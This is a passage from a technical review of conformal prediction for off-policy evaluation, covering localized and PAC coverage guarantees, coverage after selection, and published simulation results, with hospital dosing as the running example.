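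The table shows what is needed to guarantee 85 percent coverage within a ball of radius r (all contexts at most r from a chosen centre), if patients are evenly spread inside it. The last column gives the number of calibration patients the ball must contain for an average of nine to lie within h of the prototype.

| Features | Largest bandwidth, as a share of r | Calibration patients needed in the ball |
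|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 360 |
| 2 | 1.3% | about 56,000 |
| 3 | 0.85% | about 15 million |

These numbers come from a worst-case bound, and coverage in a particular hospital may be much better. Smoothness helps, for example. Under its regularity conditions, *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* gives a per-context error of order 1/√(n·hᵈ) + h for both localized methods, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With the bandwidth h chosen to balance the two terms, halving the error takes 2ᵈ⁺² times as many episodes, which is 8 times as many with one feature and 256 times as many with six.

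In their one-feature experiments, Hore and Barber drew contexts from a standard normal distribution and made the noise depend on the context. They used 2,000 points each for fitting the model, calibration and testing, and repeated this 50 times with Gaussian bandwidths from 0.1 to 1.6. Guan's method and the randomized method had 90 percent marginal coverage at every bandwidth, while the basic version's coverage was above or below 90 percent depending on the bandwidth. The intervals widened and narrowed with the noise at small bandwidths but had nearly constant width at large ones.

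Intervals at the edges of the population were too wide, more so with Guan's method. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the calibration set is equivalent to about 280 equally weighted points at the centre of the distribution but only about 3 at three standard deviations from it. Unusual patients have the fewest neighbours, though they are the ones for whom a hospital might most want a local answer.

*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* reports a simulation with ten features in which localization achieved very little. The simulation was repeated 50 times, with 1,000 training points, 500 calibration points and three patterns of noise. In pattern A, the noise depended on how far each feature's size was from its average size. In pattern B, it rose exponentially with each feature's size, and in pattern C it rose more gently. The table gives the average distance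 between a test context's coverage and 90 percent, in percentage points.

| Method | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split conformal | 10.4 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Guan's localized method | 10.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Score adjusted by linear quantile regression | 10.3 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Score adjusted by a quantile forest | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Score adjusted by boosted trees | 9.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

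The tree-based scores roughly halved the error in patterns B and C. A tree can learn which features matter, whereas a kernel treats patients as different if they differ in any feature. Linear quantile regression couldn't represent these patterns and was no better than ignoring them. No method helped much in pattern A, even though every method had marginal coverage close to 90 percent.

### Limiting the size of local failures

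A different compromise is to limit how badly local miss rates can vary, without promising that any particular one is low. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* takes a random point z and defines m(z) as the miss rate among patients near z, averaged with kernel weights. Its guarantee is

(average of m(z)ᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ α,

where the average also runs over calibration sets. With k = 1, this limits only the average miss rate, in the same way as marginal coverage. Larger values of k penalize high local miss rates more heavily. If a share p of the points z have miss rate m, then p·mᵏ ≤ αᵏ, so

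m ≤ α / p^(1/k).

If the neighbourhoods are small enough to separate frail patients from steady ones, the miss rate for the frail tenth of patients is at most 100 percent at k = 1, 32 percent at k = 2 and 22 percent at k = 3. At α = 0.1 and k = 2, the probability that a random neighbourhood has a miss rate of 20 percent or more is at most a quarter.

The method estimates squared miss rates from pairs of patients. If the miss rate near z is m(z), the intervals for two independent patients from that neighbourhood both miss with probability m(z)². The analyst splits the calibration set into pairs, draws a random z for each pair, and weights the pair by how close both patients are to z. The analyst then chooses the smallest threshold for which the weighted share of double misses is at most α², with a small finite-sample correction. The guarantee holds for any distribution, except that the normalization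 of the kernel weights must be estimated.

The method still uses one threshold for everybody. With the absolute error as the score, it would protect frail patients by raising everyone's half-width from 2.32 to about 10 days, and steady patients' intervals would almost never miss. In the simulation where the standard deviation was 1 or 5, the method widened the intervals when the score was poor, but gave nearly the same intervals as split conformal prediction when the score used good quantile estimates.

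The paper also reports tight control with ten features, each between 0 and 5, but the neighbourhoods were hardly local. Two points drawn uniformly from that space are typically about 6.5 apart, and even at the smallest of the three bandwidths (5, 10 and 15), a patient at that distance gets 43 percent of the maximum weight. The paper recommends k = 2 for most uses, because larger values need far more data to keep the intervals short.

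### Per-context coverage in the limit, under a new policy

The results so far assume that the policy stays the same. Taufiq and colleagues prove a per-context result for a new policy, using the quantile score with estimates of the low and high quantiles under the target policy. It has three conditions:

1. The average error of the estimated policy weights tends to zero as the training set grows.
2. Near the two true quantiles, the density of returns under the target policy lies between two fixed positive numbers, the same for all contexts.
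3. The errors of the estimated quantiles tend to zero, on average over contexts.

Then, for any positive t, the probability that a new patient's coverage is below 1 − α − t tends to zero as the training and calibration sets grow. Some contexts can still have poor coverage at any sample size, as long as they become rare. The hospital also can't use this result to work out how many records are enough.

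The second condition can fail for rare disasters. Suppose some patients have a 5 percent chance of a bleed that keeps them in hospital for more than 60 days, and otherwise stay less than 20. The 95 percent quantile of their length of stay is at the edge of a gap where the density is zero. If a model estimates the chance of a bleed at 4 percent, its upper quantile is below 20 days, but if it estimates 6 percent, the quantile is above 60.

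Taufiq and colleagues call the third condition "rather strong". The records contain returns under the old policy, so the analyst has to reweight them to estimate quantiles under the new one, which requires good policy weights. Bad weights can spoil both the calibration and the quantiles, so this result lacks the *double robustness* of some related results, which still hold if one of two estimates is wrong.

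A seemingly easier option is to estimate the quantiles from the old records without reweighting, as they did in their own simulation, and leave the correction to the calibration. This preserves marginal coverage but may not preserve per-context coverage. Suppose that for a tenth of patients, length of stay has the same mean after either dose, but a standard deviation of 1 day after the low dose and 10 days after the high dose. The old policy gave these patients the high dose 2 percent of the time, and the new one always does. The other patients' treatment doesn't change, and their standard deviation is 1 day. In the old records, the group's 5 and 95 percent quantiles are about 1.7 days from the mean, almost the same as for the other patients. Under the new policy, they are 16.4 days from it. Even with exact weights and a very large calibration set, coverage in this group is about 19 percent,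 while overall coverage is 90 percent.

Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty. They use artificial doses to select episodes from both the training records and the calibration set, so ordinary quantile regression on the selected episodes estimates the right quantiles. They compare the resulting interval with the *oracle interval*, which runs between the true quantiles and has exactly 1 − α coverage at every context if returns are continuous. They prove that, for a single decision with known dosing probabilities and consistent quantile estimates, the total length of the regions covered by only one of the two intervals tends to zero in probability.

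A small difference in length guarantees a small difference in coverage only if returns aren't too concentrated. For a steady patient, the density is at most 0.4 per day, so a 0.1-day difference in length changes coverage by at most 4 percentage points. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. In the six-dose example, the selection would leave only about 156 of 10,000 training records for the quantile regression.

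### Multiplying kernel weights by policy weights

An analyst can also localize under a new policy by giving calibration episode i a mass proportional to

H(Xᵢ, x̃) × w(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).

The candidate return y gets the corresponding mass, H(x, x̃) × w(x,y), at infinity. With exact policy weights, the proof for the random prototype still holds, because the kernel corrects for the information the prototype gives about the new patient's context and the policy weight corrects for the change in returns at that context. Coverage given the prototype is therefore at least 1 − α, and the bound for any set of contexts also holds.

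*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* proposes a product of this kind for when the mix of contexts changes, replacing the policy weight with a known density ratio. It reports tests of density ratios with other conditional methods, including Guan's. When the ten features varied 20 percent more in the test population than in the calibration set, Guan's method covered 83 percent of outcomes in noise pattern B without the ratio and 91 percent with it. The average error at individual contexts was still 6.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for context weights alone. The density ratio depends only on the context, so these results don't show how well the product works with policy weights, which also depend on the return.

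The two kinds of weight each reduce the effective sample size, and the reductions multiply. Suppose each of d features is evenly spread over its range, and the kernel keeps only patients within a tenth of that range of the prototype on every feature. It then keeps 0.2ᵈ of the patients. With the earlier dose probabilities of 50 and 80 percent, each decision divides the effective sample size by a further 1.36. The table starts from 10,000 calibration episodes.

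| Features | 1 decision | 6 decisions | 12 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,471 | 316 | 50 |
| 2 | 294 | 63 | 10 |
| 3 | 59 | 13 | 2 |

As before, the raw products of ratios can make these figures somewhat too low. But the true numbers may be much lower where the new policy differs most from the old one, because the 1.36 is specific to these dose probabilities.

Like separate calibration, localizing makes a shortage of evidence easier to see. With two features, about 400 episodes are near the prototype and their policy weights sum to roughly 400, so any return with a weight above about 44 has an infinite threshold. A stay that occurs only after twelve high doses has a weight of 1.6¹², or about 281, so its threshold is infinite. Without localization, the 10,000 episodes would give it a finite threshold.

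The hospital can keep more of its data by measuring closeness on a single number, such as each patient's predicted spread under the new policy. The first row of the table then applies, however many features the model uses, but the local guarantee is about patients with similar predicted spreads. If the model predicts the same spread for frail and steady patients, the kernel can't separate them.

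## What does the guarantee say about one episode, many episodes, and episodes the interval selects?

Named groups and localization make the 90 percent guarantee more specific to the individual patient, but it is still a coverage rate over repetitions of the procedure. Its usefulness depends on whether the hospital reads one interval for one patient, relies on the same calibration for years, or uses the intervals to decide who gets the new dosing rule.

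### One patient

The 90 percent guarantee describes how often the interval would contain the stay if the hospital repeated the whole procedure, each time collecting a new calibration set, computing the threshold, waiting for the next patient and comparing the interval with the stay. It doesn't support telling a patient whose interval runs from 5 to 23 days that their stay has a 90 percent chance of falling in that range. Given that patient's context and the hospital's existing calibration set, the chance is a particular number that nobody knows. In the example with steady and frail patients, it was 98 percent for the steady and 18 percent for the frail.

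Once we see the interval, the probability that it contains the return is sometimes clearly not 90 percent. An infinite interval is certain to contain the return. The coin toss from the impossibility theorem has 90 percent coverage at every context, but when it produces the empty set, that set cannot contain the return.

### Limits that apply at every step

A return is a total, so different episodes can have the same return. One patient may spend two days in hospital every month for six months, and another may spend 12 days in a row there after a serious bleed. Both have a return of 12 days.

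An interval for hospital days doesn't limit how long a patient's blood takes to clot, so it can't show that clotting time never exceeded a safe maximum. Even if the safety requirement is at most 5 hospital days in any month, a six-month total of at most 23 days implies only that no month exceeded 23. When rewards can offset penalties, a bound on the total doesn't even limit the penalty at a single step. For example, a delivery robot that earns 100 points for a parcel and loses 50 for hitting someone can hit someone and still finish with a good return.

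The remedy is to calibrate the quantity the requirement concerns, such as the number of hospital days in the patient's worst month. This works because the rank argument applies to any number computed from an episode. With a new policy, the policy weights must describe the worst month rather than the total. Zhang and colleagues' selected episodes need no such change, because the whole episode, not just its total, has the target policy's distribution.

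Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*, take this approach with a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while avoiding another. They record the smallest safety margin in each run. It is zero or negative if the car comes too close to another vehicle or leaves the road at any point, so a guarantee about the smallest margin covers the whole run. Separate guarantees for each step would be much weaker, because 94 percent intervals would allow an average of 12 misses in a run of the maximum 200 steps.

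### Coverage once the calibration set is fixed

If the policy doesn't change, episodes are independent, and scores have a continuous distribution, then the coverage that a hospital gets from one fixed calibration set follows a Beta distribution. Let F(s) be the probability that a new episode's score is at most s, and let q̂ be the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The interval contains the new return when the new score is at most q̂, so the coverage for this calibration set is F(q̂).

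1. Replace every calibration score Sᵢ by Uᵢ = F(Sᵢ). This keeps the scores in the same order, so F(q̂) is the k-th smallest of the Uᵢ.
2. Each Uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, Uᵢ is below 0.7 when Sᵢ is below the 70 percent quantile of the scores, which happens 70 percent of the time.
3. The k-th smallest Uᵢ is at most t exactly when at least k of the n values are at most t. Each value is at most t with probability t, so

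P(coverage ≤ t) = P(Binomial(n, t) ≥ k).

This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). The standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 episodes and 1 point with 1,000. Neither the shape of the cost distribution nor the quality of the model affects this result. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that ties between scores can only shift the distribution towards higher coverage.

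The derivation requires independent episodes, and exchangeability isn't enough. If the entire population is 20 patients and 19 of them form the calibration set, the interval either contains the remaining patient's return or doesn't, so coverage for a given calibration set is 0 or 100 percent.

The score must also be fixed before calibration. In *full conformal prediction*, the analyst refits the model for each candidate return with the new patient included, and so doesn't have to split the records. This method has the same marginal guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with large data sets and a target of 90 percent, there is a probability close to 10 percent of drawing a data set whose intervals miss every future return. The score is deliberately artificial, and they expect ordinary scores often to behave much better.

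### PAC guarantees

With the standard threshold, true coverage is below 90 percent for nearly half of all calibration sets. A hospital may prefer a guarantee that its own set is probably good enough. An interval method is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, if

P(coverage for the calibration set ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of drawing a bad calibration set.

To get this guarantee, the analyst uses a higher-ranked score as the threshold. Let j be the largest number for which P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ j) is at most δ. The threshold is the score in position n − j, which leaves j calibration scores above it. Coverage falls short only if this threshold is below the true 90 percent quantile of the scores, which means that at most j calibration scores lie above that quantile. Each score lies above it with probability α, so the probability that at most j do is at most δ.

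With 100 episodes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the chance that at most four scores lie above the true quantile is 2.4 percent, and the chance that at most five do is 5.8 percent. Only the first is below δ, so j = 4 and the threshold is the 96th smallest score, compared with the 91st in the standard method.

| Calibration episodes | SD of coverage (points) | Standard threshold | Chance that its coverage is below 90% | PAC threshold, δ = 5% | Average coverage, PAC |
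|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 5.4 | 27th | 43% | 29th | 96.7% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 91st | 45% | 96th | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 901st | 48% | 916th | 91.5% |

A finite PAC threshold at these levels requires at least 29 episodes, compared with nine for marginal coverage.

A PAC guarantee still averages over patients. In the population of 90 percent steady and 10 percent frail patients, the PAC threshold for 1,000 episodes typically increases the interval's half-width from 2.32 to about 2.7 days, which raises coverage for frail patients from 18 to 21 percent.

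### PAC intervals for a new policy

The Beta distribution doesn't apply to weighted calibration sets. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, avoid the weights by turning the old records into a smaller set of episodes that look as if they came from the new policy. Their method is for contextual bandits, which are problems with a single decision.

For each recorded episode, they divide the target policy's probability of giving the recorded dose by the behaviour policy's probability of giving it. They keep the episode with probability equal to this ratio divided by B, the largest value the ratio can take in any context. This technique is called *rejection sampling*. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy gives a high dose with probability 50 percent and the target policy with probability 80 percent, so the ratio is 1.6 for high doses and 0.4 for low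 ones. B is therefore 1.6, and the hospital would keep every high-dose episode and a quarter of the low-dose ones. High doses would make up 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80 percent, of the remaining episodes, as the new rule requires.

The kept episodes are independent draws from the target policy's distribution of contexts and returns. The analyst estimates the low and high quantiles on one part of them and applies the PAC threshold to the rest. Wan and colleagues prove that this gives a PAC guarantee at any sample size if the original episodes are independent, the analyst knows the behaviour policy, and B is finite. They also assume that the doctors' choices depend only on recorded information. They use the binomial threshold rather than a simpler correction by Vovk, which would need 150 kept calibration episodes instead of 29 at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

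They also show that the method isn't needlessly conservative in large samples. If scores have no ties, the probability of reaching the target coverage approaches 1 − δ, and coverage approaches 1 − α. If the quantile estimates are consistent and a regularity condition holds, the intervals approach the ones that someone who knew the true quantiles would report.

The method keeps an average of one in every B episodes, and a single unusual group can make B large. In the earlier example where only the kidney patients' treatment changes, B is 0.80/0.02 = 40. The hospital keeps about 25 of its 1,000 calibration episodes, although the two policies agree for 900 of them. That is too few for a finite PAC threshold at δ = 0.05, so in most cases every patient gets an infinite interval. The weighted method gave finite intervals in this example but missed most of the long stays.

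With an estimated behaviour policy, the miss rate is at most α plus the average absolute error of the estimated ratios, again with probability 1 − δ. Rescaling the estimates to average 1 halves this added loss, making it equal to the loss in the marginal guarantee. Wan and colleagues bound the error when the analyst picks the most likely behaviour policy from a finite list that includes the true one. Their bound is loose, so with 100 candidate policies, ratios of at most 2 and a 5 percent chance that the error bound fails, the hospital would need about 97,000 training records to limit the loss to 5 percentage points.

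In their simulation, the action was continuous, like a dose in milligrams, and the target coverage was 80 percent. Each of 1,000 runs used 2,000 episodes, half of them for calibration. Taufiq and colleagues' method generally fell short of the target, while both methods based on rejection sampling, one with the standard threshold and one with the PAC threshold, reached it in most runs. Lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.01 made the intervals only moderately longer. But Taufiq and colleagues' method relied on a reward model that had the wrong shape in this simulation, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of not needing a reward model.

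Wan and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work. If the dosing probabilities are known, the same rejection step can use the product of the ratios over all six months. The largest product is 1.6⁶, so the hospital would keep about one episode in 17 and need roughly 490 recorded episodes to keep 29 for calibration.

### Twenty patients in a row

If a hospital uses 90 percent intervals for 20 independent patients and the calibration set is very large, two of the intervals miss on average. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

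Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the probability that m intervals in a row are all right is at least (1 − α)ᵐ for any size of calibration set, and approaches this value as the set grows. The probability is higher with small calibration sets because all the patients share one threshold, which tends to cover everyone when it is high and to miss several patients at once when it is low. With 19 calibration episodes, all 20 intervals are right 23 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for 99 episodes.

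If a single miss among the 20 would be serious, the hospital can use the largest of the 180 calibration scores as its threshold. The largest of all 200 scores has a 180/200 chance of belonging to a calibration episode, and if it does, all 20 intervals contain their returns. The hospital can therefore be 90 percent confident in the whole batch, but each interval has to be wide enough to cover its return about 99.4 percent of the time.

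These calculations treat each episode as a new random patient, but in practice the same patients come back. Suppose 100 patients each have ten six-month episodes, ten of the patients are frail, and the half-width is 2.32 days. The hospital can expect about 100 misses in 1,000 episodes, as planned. The ten frail patients account for 82 of them, or about eight each in five years, while a steady patient averages one miss in 25 years. Misses also recur for a robot that always starts from the same badly covered position.

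Per-context coverage would help the frail patients, but it doesn't rule out repeated misses. Among patients with identical records, one in ten might carry an unmeasured gene that always makes their stays much longer. The intervals could miss every stay by a carrier and cover all the others, and coverage for that context would still be 90 percent.

An episode can also change the context of the next one. If a serious bleed leaves a steady patient frail, the share of frail patients grows and overall coverage falls.

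Recalibrating after every episode prevents one unlucky calibration set from affecting coverage for years. If each new episode joins the calibration set and all episodes are exchangeable, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the ranks of successive scores are independent, so the misses are too. The long-run miss rate then settles at 10 percent. The hospital can do this only after the new policy is in use and producing its own episodes. Even then, the misses can still fall mostly on frail patients.

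### Using the policy only where the bound is low

A hospital might calibrate an upper bound U(X) on each patient's outcome and use the new dosing rule only for patients whose U(X) is below the safety limit d of 30 days. It might then expect at most 10 percent of these patients to exceed the limit.

If a selected patient exceeds the limit, their cost is above d and therefore above U(X), so the episode is a miss. This gives

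P(selected and violation) ≤ P(miss) ≤ α,

and dividing by the probability of selection gives

P(violation, given selected) ≤ α / P(selected).

If α = 0.1 and the hospital selects a fifth of patients, up to 50 percent of the selected patients could exceed the limit. The calculation is the same as for the miss rate in a group, except that the hospital forms this group by choosing patients with low bounds. With estimated policy weights, α becomes α + Δ_w.

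Violations can come as close to this bound as we like. Suppose 80 percent of patients are visibly ill, and the model predicts 40 days for each of them and is never wrong by more than 2 days. The other 20 percent look healthy, and the model predicts 10 days for each. Of these, 51 percent stay within 2 days of the prediction, and 49 percent have a serious bleed and stay more than 60 days. Bleeds therefore occur in 9.8 percent of all episodes. The scores, y − f̂(x), are at most 2 in the other 90.2 percent, so with a large enough calibration set the threshold is also at most 2 days.

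The bound is about 42 days for patients who look ill and 12 days for those who look healthy. The hospital selects everyone who looks healthy, and 49 percent of them exceed the limit, even though marginal coverage is 90 percent and the model's prediction of 10 days is close to their median stay. As the share of bleeds approaches half, the violation rate approaches 50 percent.

Per-context coverage would prevent this, as long as it holds for the calibration set in use. Every patient would then have at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding their own bound, and the same limit would apply to the selected patients as a group. In the example, the bound for patients who look healthy would have to include most of the bleeds, so it would be above 60 days and the hospital would select nobody. Coverage that holds only on average over calibration sets or coin tosses isn't enough. If the hospital used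 the coin toss and treated the empty set as a bound below 30, it would select only patients whose set was empty, and an empty set always misses.

Selection can also cause problems in less extreme cases. Suppose patients' true mean stays are normally distributed around 40 days with a standard deviation of 10. The model's predictions differ from these means by independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 days, and actual stays vary around the means with the same standard deviation. The 90 percent upper bound is the prediction plus 9.1 days, and the hospital selects the 4.4 percent of patients with predictions below 20.9 days. The model's predictions are too low for many of these patients. About 26 percent of the selected patients exceed their own bound, and 11 percent exceed the limit. A model whose predictions were right on average at every predicted value would avoid this problem.

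### Calibrating for the selected patients

Calibrating on the patients the rule would select can restore coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a method for selection rules that treat the new patient and the calibration patients alike, such as "predicted cost below 20 days" or "the 50 lowest predictions". The analyst applies the rule to all n + 1 patients and computes the threshold from the selected calibration patients only. Given which patients the rule selected, their episodes are still exchangeable, so the usual rank argument gives at least 90 percent coverage among selected patients when the policy hasn't changed.

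In the example above, the rule "predicted cost below 20 days" selects the patients who look healthy. Nearly half of their calibration episodes are bleeds, so the new upper bound is above 60 days, which is a reason for the hospital not to use the new policy for them. But if the hospital recalibrates and then treats only the selected patients whose new bound is below 30 days, it makes a second selection, and the 90 percent guarantee no longer applies to the people it treats.

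The rule "U(X) is below 30 days" treats the new patient differently from the calibration patients, because the threshold inside U is computed from the calibration patients alone. Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren's 2024 method also handles such rules. For each candidate return, the analyst swaps the new patient with each calibration patient and checks whether the rule would have selected that calibration patient. The analyst then computes the threshold for that candidate from only the calibration patients who pass. Given the n + 1 episodes but not their order, each is equally likely to be the new one. If we also know that the rule selected the new patient, only the episodes that pass the swap test remain possible, and they are still equally likely, so coverage given selection is at least 90 percent.

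Jin and Emmanuel Candès had taken a different approach in 2023. Their method chooses the patients itself and controls the *false discovery rate*, which here is the expected share of selected patients who exceed the limit. In one version, each new patient gets the number

p = (1 + number of calibration patients who exceeded the limit and had a prediction no higher than this patient's) / (n + 1).

A small p means that very few patients with predictions that low exceeded the limit. For any t, the probability that a patient both exceeds the limit and has p at most t is at most t. This is because, if no two predictions are equal, at most t(n + 1) of the n + 1 exchangeable patients can meet both conditions.

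The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control the false discovery rate, is then used to choose how many patients to select. With m new patients and a target rate of 10 percent, it finds the largest r for which at least r patients have p ≤ 0.1 × r/m and selects the patients who meet that cutoff. For example, selecting 40 of 200 new patients requires p ≤ 0.02. With 999 calibration episodes, this means that at most 19 calibration patients with predictions that low may have exceeded the limit. If about 200 calibration patients have such predictions, at most 9.5 percent of them may have exceeded it. Among the patients who look healthy in the example, about 98 of 200 exceeded the limit, so the method would select nobody.

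This controls violations directly, unlike coverage given selection. But the 10 percent is an average over batches and calibration sets, and a batch with nobody selected counts as zero. A method that selected patients in only one batch out of ten could have violations for all of them and still average 10 percent.

If the hospital fixes a cutoff on the prediction before it looks at the calibration outcomes, it can also count the violations among calibration patients with predictions below the cutoff. Suppose the policy hasn't changed and at most four of 100 such patients exceeded the limit. The binomial argument behind the PAC threshold then gives 95 percent confidence that the violation rate for patients with predictions below the cutoff is at most 10 percent.

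### Selection when the policy changes

All of these methods assume that the calibration episodes and the new episode come from the same policy. In 2023, Jin and Candès extended their method to changes in the mix of contexts, using weights that depend only on the context. Weights for a change in policy also depend on the return, which the hospital doesn't know for a new patient when it has to decide.

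Rejection sampling avoids this problem when the dosing probabilities are known. The kept episodes are draws from the new policy, so the analyst can use them as the calibration set in any of these methods, including the simple count. The swap argument also works with exact policy weights. Given the n + 1 episodes, the new one is episode i with probability proportional to its weight, and this remains true among the episodes that pass the swap test. A weighted quantile of their scores therefore gives at least 90 percent coverage given selection. In both approaches, the policy change and the selection each reduce the number of episodes available.

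Selection within an episode is harder because it changes what happens next. Tabbara and colleagues let the car's ordinary controller act only when a conformal lower bound on the safety margin is positive, and otherwise hand control to a learned safety controller. They acknowledge that this switching can break exchangeability, since the calibration states came from runs with a different switching rule. Violation rates did not fall steadily as α decreased, although stricter bounds should have made the car safer. At α = 0.06, five safety controllers that differed only in their random starting values had violation rates of 2 to 22 percent in 50 trials each, compared with 46 percent for the ordinary controller alone.

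They therefore add a second stage, in which they fix the switching rule, run the complete system and count the failed runs. When the system could choose among all five controllers at every step, two of 50 runs failed. They derive a Beta distribution for the probability of a safe run. Their proof sets α from the number of failures, but conformal prediction requires α to be fixed in advance. The distribution's lower quantiles can still be used as confidence limits because they match the standard binomial ones. For two failures in 50 runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is 12 percent.

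## What have published tests shown, and how can uneven coverage be detected?

Most published tests of off-policy intervals are simulations, where a researcher can easily measure per-context coverage by running the new policy thousands of times from the same start state. However, Taufiq and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Foffano and colleagues report coverage averaged over contexts. Only Taufiq and colleagues break it down further, by relevance grade, which is an outcome rather than a context.

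### A simulation with four actions

The main simulation by Taufiq and colleagues has one feature, x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. There are four actions, numbered 1 to 4, and the return is the action's number times x, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each context has one special action, which depends on how far x is from zero: action 1 if the distance is less than 1, action 2 if it is between 1 and 2, action 3 if it is between 2 and 3, and action 4 if it is greater. The old policy chooses the special action 10 percent of the time and each of the others 30 percent, while the new policies choose the special action more often. Taufiq and colleagues trained on 1,000 episodes, calibrated on 5,000, and averaged coverage over ten runs.

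| Method | Special action 10% of the time (no change) | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Weighted conformal, true weights | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Standard conformal, ignoring the change | 90% | 87% | 85% |
| Ranges sampled from the estimated outcome model | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| Reweighted quantile regression, no calibration | 82% | 76% | 70% |

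The last row matters because the paper's limit theorem on per-context coverage depends on good quantile estimates. In this test, reweighted quantile regression gave poor ones, even when the policy didn't change.

The paper gives the formulas behind the simulation, so we can also calculate coverage at each x. We assume exact weights, exact quantiles of the returns under the old policy, and a very large calibration set. Where x is above 3, the old policy chose action 4 in a tenth of episodes, and these had the highest returns, centred on 4x. Half of these returns lie above the old policy's 95 percent quantile, so that quantile is about 4x. Under the new policy that differs most from the old one, action 4 produces 70 percent of the returns, and half of these exceed the old quantile. The same happens at the lower end where x is below −3.

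Weighted calibration then moves both ends of every interval outwards by about 0.46, which brings overall coverage to 90 percent. But coverage is only about 77 percent where x is more than 3 from zero, which is 32 percent of contexts, and about 96 percent elsewhere. If the analyst ignores the policy change, coverage in the outer contexts is about 63 percent. (The same calculation gives 83 percent overall in that case, close to the 85 percent in the table.)

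Taufiq and colleagues also plot the intervals from one run against x, next to the ideal intervals. Their method's intervals are much closer to the ideal than those of the competing methods, but the plot doesn't measure coverage at each x.

### Website recommendations

Taufiq and colleagues ran their real-data test on a Microsoft data set of websites and users. A policy recommends one of five websites, and the return is the website's relevance grade. The old policy half the time picked the site that a model rated most relevant, and the new policies picked it 10 to 50 percent of the time. Weighted intervals covered 89 to 91 percent of grades. Intervals that ignored the policy change covered 91 to 96 percent, so here they were too cautious.

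Calibrating separately for each relevance grade fixed the low coverage of uncommon grades, bringing coverage to at least 92.8 percent for every grade and 94.1 percent overall. The paper mentions male and female users as groups that might need equal coverage, but the experiments don't compare them. Further tests on six classification data sets give only overall coverage, which was between 90 and 95 percent for the weighted method.

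### Sequences of treatments and a video platform

Zhang and colleagues simulated problems with one to five decisions, using 2,000 recorded episodes per simulation, three quarters of them for training. For the problems with one and two decisions, they ran 100 simulations and tested the intervals on 10,000 new episodes each time. In the single-decision problem, the standard deviation of the noise ranged from 1 to 10 depending on the patient's features and treatment, so coverage could easily have differed between patients. The results give average coverage, which was close to 90 percent in most settings, even with 100 features, while methods designed for the expected return fell well short of 90 percent.

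The researchers tested four versions of their method. The basic version keeps only the episodes whose artificial treatments match the real ones. The second keeps every episode and weights it by its chance of matching. The third repeats the random selection 50 or 100 times and combines the resulting intervals. The fourth combines the second and third. Repeating the selection made the results much less variable. But the theorem for repeated selection uses a miss rate of α/2 for each interval, and the researchers used α in their tests to get shorter intervals, so the theorem doesn't apply to the intervals they tested.

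Their real data came from an experiment on a short-video app with two million daily users. The app showed some users a pop-up recommending its search function, and the return was how often a user searched afterwards. A few users searched far more than the rest. The company knew each user's probability of getting the pop-up. The researchers used half of the data to learn a new policy and the other half to evaluate it, with ten-fold cross-validation. Coverage was 91.0 percent for the basic version, 89.6 percent with weighting, 90.5 percent with repeated selection and 90.4 percent with both.

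These figures are averages over users. Coverage could be 90.4 percent overall but only 4 percent among a tenth of users, such as those who searched most before the experiment, if the intervals contained the true value for every other user.

The paper's exact coverage theorem, for known treatment probabilities, guarantees only marginal coverage, which is averaged over initial states. The abstract can suggest a stronger guarantee because it describes intervals for the return "starting from any initial state" and a proposal that "focuses on the individual effect". "Individual effect" here means the outcome of one episode from a given state, not the average outcome over all states.

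### Inventory control

Foffano and colleagues simulated a warehouse with room for ten items. Each day, an agent decided how many items to order and then faced random demand. The start state was the initial stock, so it had only 11 possible values. Every policy placed either the best order or a random one. The old policy ordered randomly 40 percent of the time, and the new ones between 15 and 65 percent. Episodes lasted 20 or 40 days. For each of two sets of costs and demand, they averaged coverage over 30 runs with 2,000 test starts each.

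With 20-day episodes, the version with a single threshold kept its 90 percent coverage for every new policy, but its intervals became wider as the policies diverged. Using separate thresholds for the two ends gave narrower intervals. A competing method that used bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the records) lost coverage quickly as the policies diverged, especially with 40-day episodes.

The plots show only average coverage, although breaking it down by stock level would have needed no further simulation. If all stock levels are equally common, the 2,000 test starts in each run include about 180 at each level.

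A breakdown would have been especially useful for the version that uses the return itself as the score. With a large calibration set, this version gives nearly the same interval to every start state. That may do little harm in a warehouse, where the first day's stock probably has little effect after 20 days. In a hospital, frail and steady patients would get nearly the same interval, and average coverage would still be 90 percent.

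### Three ways to look for uneven coverage

Suppose for now that the hospital has test episodes from the new policy that it did not use to fit the model or calibrate the intervals. The simplest diagnostic is coverage by group, which is how often the intervals contain the return in each group. The analyst reports the lowest group coverage or the groups' average distance from 90 percent. This can only reveal problems that change the overall coverage of at least one chosen group.

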